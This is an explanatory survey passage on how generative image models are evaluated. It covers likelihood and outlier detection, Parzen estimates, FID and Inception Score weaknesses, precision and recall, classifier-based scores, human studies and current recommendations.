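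The failure does not affect every model with a likelihood. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels, and also with masked autoregressive flows (MAFs), normalizing flows that transform each value according to the values before it. But a better likelihood did not bring better outlier detection. The table shows models trained on small pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the outliers. The last column is the AUC, which measures how well the likelihoods separate the two sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

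| Model | Log-likelihood, clothing (higher is better) | Log-likelihood, digits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 0.87 |
| MAF, 5 layers | 613 | −517 | 0.92 |
| MAF, 10 layers | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.74 |
| BNAF, a more flexible flow | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.50 |

The model with the best likelihood did no better than chance at detecting outliers. Just and Ghosal tested only two pairs of datasets, so their results don't establish which models are safe to use. An evaluator has to test a detector on outliers, because they can't tell from its likelihood on ordinary images how well it will work.

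### Why not estimate a likelihood from samples?

In 2015, a common substitute for the likelihood of a GAN was the Parzen window estimate, which is higher when a model's samples are closer to the test images. Theis and colleagues collected published estimates for MNIST and added two of their own. One was for real training images, and the other was for a model that grouped images into 10,000 clusters with k-means and output the average of a random cluster.

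| Model | Parzen estimate, nats (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 |
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| GMMN | 147 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 |
| Diffusion | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| True distribution | 243 |
| GMMN with autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means | 313 |

Real digits, which are samples from the true distribution, scored lower than two models. The k-means model scored highest, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to everything except its 10,000 stored images.

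Parzen window estimates give high scores to averages because an average lies closer to new data than other data points do. In a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the squared distance between two independent samples averages 1,568, but the squared distance from a sample to the centre averages only 784. Even the nearest of 10,000 samples is typically at a squared distance of about 1,300. A model that always outputs the centre therefore gets a better Parzen estimate than the true distribution. Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, approaching the true value would take an infeasible number of samples. They advise against Parzen window estimates unless an application specifically requires that loss.

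### What FID and the Inception Score miss

A model meant to produce images should be scored on the images it generates. FID and the Inception Score do this only through a few statistics of one network's output.

FID uses only the mean and covariance of the Inception features, so two very different sets of images can have an FID of zero. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise to match ImageNet's feature mean and covariance. The resulting images still looked like noise, but they had a better FID (24.7) than 512 real images held out from the reference set (58.6). Both figures are high because the sets are so small. Ordinary generators don't train this way, but some recent ones train directly on the Fréchet distance.

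FID also doesn't show whether a generator's samples vary too little or too much. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real images, generators with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both have an FID of 0.25, even though the first leaves out some real images and the second produces images that don't belong. The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a generator can reach the maximum with one perfect picture per class.

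The feature network matters as much as the formula. Inception was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image influence Inception's features and found that, in portraits, these were typically not parts of the face. *TRIG* (2026), a study of texture realism, cites work showing that the score also changes with how a program resizes or compresses images, and that FID's bias with limited samples differs from model to model.

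The choice of reference photographs also affects FID. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images, according to a model trained to predict human preferences. FID also improved when the reference set consisted of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned everyday photographs. The pattern persisted when DINOv2 features replaced Inception features. The study covers only one generator and six datasets, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports the same reversal when guidance becomes stronger.

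Neither score penalises copying of training images, and other ways of detecting it are unreliable. Researchers often show samples beside their nearest training images, but Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 picture by two pixels can change which training image is nearest in pixel distance, so a model that stored slightly shifted copies could pass this check. Stein and colleagues found exact copies of CIFAR-10 training images in the output of most models they examined. When they replaced the training images with test images, which no model could have memorised, the authenticity score of Alaa and colleagues behaved almost the same, so it was measuring something other than copying.

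### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately, which avoids the problem of combining them in a single number. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. To estimate the range of real images, a program places a ball around each one in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if it lands in any ball. Recall uses the same procedure with real and generated images swapped.

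The need for two scores arose with GANs. According to *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, judging models by their samples alone was reasonable while everyone trained by maximum likelihood, but a GAN may produce better samples only because it drops more modes.

However, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that the two scores can fail to indicate when two distributions are identical. The scores are also sensitive to outliers, because a photograph far from all the others gets a huge ball, and any bad sample inside it counts as realistic. Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage as replacements. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, then ran six such pairs of scores through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every pair failed many of them. For example, no score detected a large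 difference in one dimension hidden among many identical dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores can help decide which of two models is better but not whether a model is good, and they recommend computing several and checking whether the results are consistent.

### Training a classifier on generated images

Another approach is to measure how useful the samples are for a task. Razavi and colleagues trained a classifier on VQ-VAE-2's images and tested it on real photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals call the resulting accuracy the classification accuracy score, and they also measured it for a hierarchical autoregressive model by De Fauw and colleagues.

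| Training images | Size | Classification accuracy score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.8% | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.6% | 4.22 |
| Hierarchical autoregressive model | 128 × 128 | 54.1% | 46.05 |
| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.1% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.7% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.8% | 38.05 |

The GAN has a much better FID at both sizes, but the autoregressive models beat it by 12 to 13 percentage points on classification accuracy. The per-class results suggest that the GAN drops modes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least some photographs from every class.

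Truncation, which trades a GAN's variety for quality, moved BigGAN-deep's Inception Score and classification accuracy in opposite directions. At the strictest setting, the Inception Score was 339, slightly above that of real images, and the accuracy was 5%. At a loose setting, the Inception Score fell to 109 and the accuracy rose to 43%.

The autoregressive advantage did not extend to models of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, PixelCNN scored 64% and PixelIQN 74%, compared with 72% and 76% for two GANs and 93% for real images. PixelCNN's samples were therefore worse than those of the GANs by this test as well as by FID.

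Like FID, the score does not penalise copying, since a model that reproduced its training set would match real data. It can also be high when some samples are bad. If a generator sometimes produced noise unlike any photograph, a classifier trained on its output could in principle learn to handle the noise separately and still do well on real images. The score suits people who want to train other networks on generated data, and it is a useful check on variety, but it doesn't measure realism.

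### Asking people

Human judgment is the most direct test of realism. Stein and colleagues showed more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. They collected 207,000 answers on 41 models. A model's score is the human error rate, the share of wrong answers, which would be 50% if nobody could tell the difference.

On CIFAR-10, diffusion models fooled people most often, followed by GANs, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows. Diffusion models also led on ImageNet, where Transformer-based generators tied with GANs. On the three datasets of larger images, FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models that people found more realistic. It agreed better with people on CIFAR-10, which supports using FID in the older comparisons between PixelCNN and GANs.

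Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety did not explain the disagreement between FID and human judges, even though FID compares sets of images and people judge single ones. GigaGAN's images were less varied within each class than those of most diffusion models, yet its FID was better. When they replaced Inception with DINOv2, the Fréchet distance agreed much more closely with the human error rate.

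Human studies can also miss a lack of variety. Strong guidance made one diffusion model's images more convincing to participants but much less varied within each class. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) notes that such studies are expensive, hard to scale and sensitive to their design. Stein and colleagues criticise a similar study for asking whether images were "photo-realistic" without first showing participants the collection of real images.

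### What evaluators recommend now

Stein and colleagues advise replacing Inception with DINOv2 and reporting the share of copied training images, found by direct search. Recent papers have partly followed this advice. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, and CMMD. CMMD compares features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without assuming that the features are Gaussian. One of the generators tested works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent score for that generator.

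A feature network is less useful for evaluating a generator that was trained against it, so the network used for scoring should be independent of training. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the Fréchet distance between generated images and the training set by the distance between real validation images and the training set, so a ratio of 1 matches real photographs. A generator they trained on the Inception distance reached a ratio of 0.48 with Inception features, better than real photographs, but 21 with CLIP features.

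They therefore average the ratio over six networks. The table shows some of their results for 256 by 256 ImageNet. The last model is a one-step generator that they trained further on Fréchet distances from three of the six networks, so its average overstates its quality.

| Images | FID | Average ratio, six networks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
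| VAR, 2 billion parameters | 1.97 | 6.70 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| RAE-XL (diffusion) | 1.16 | 3.26 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| pMF-H, trained on Fréchet distances | 0.77 | 1.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Three of the four generators score better than real photographs on FID, but none comes close on the average ratio. The autoregressive model BAR-L and the diffusion model RAE-XL score almost the same on every measure. VAR has higher precision and lower recall than real photographs, as expected from strong guidance. In paired comparisons, people still preferred real validation images to generated ones, even those from pMF-H, the strongest generator in the study. Yang and colleagues therefore present their average as a more robust automatic score than FID, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.
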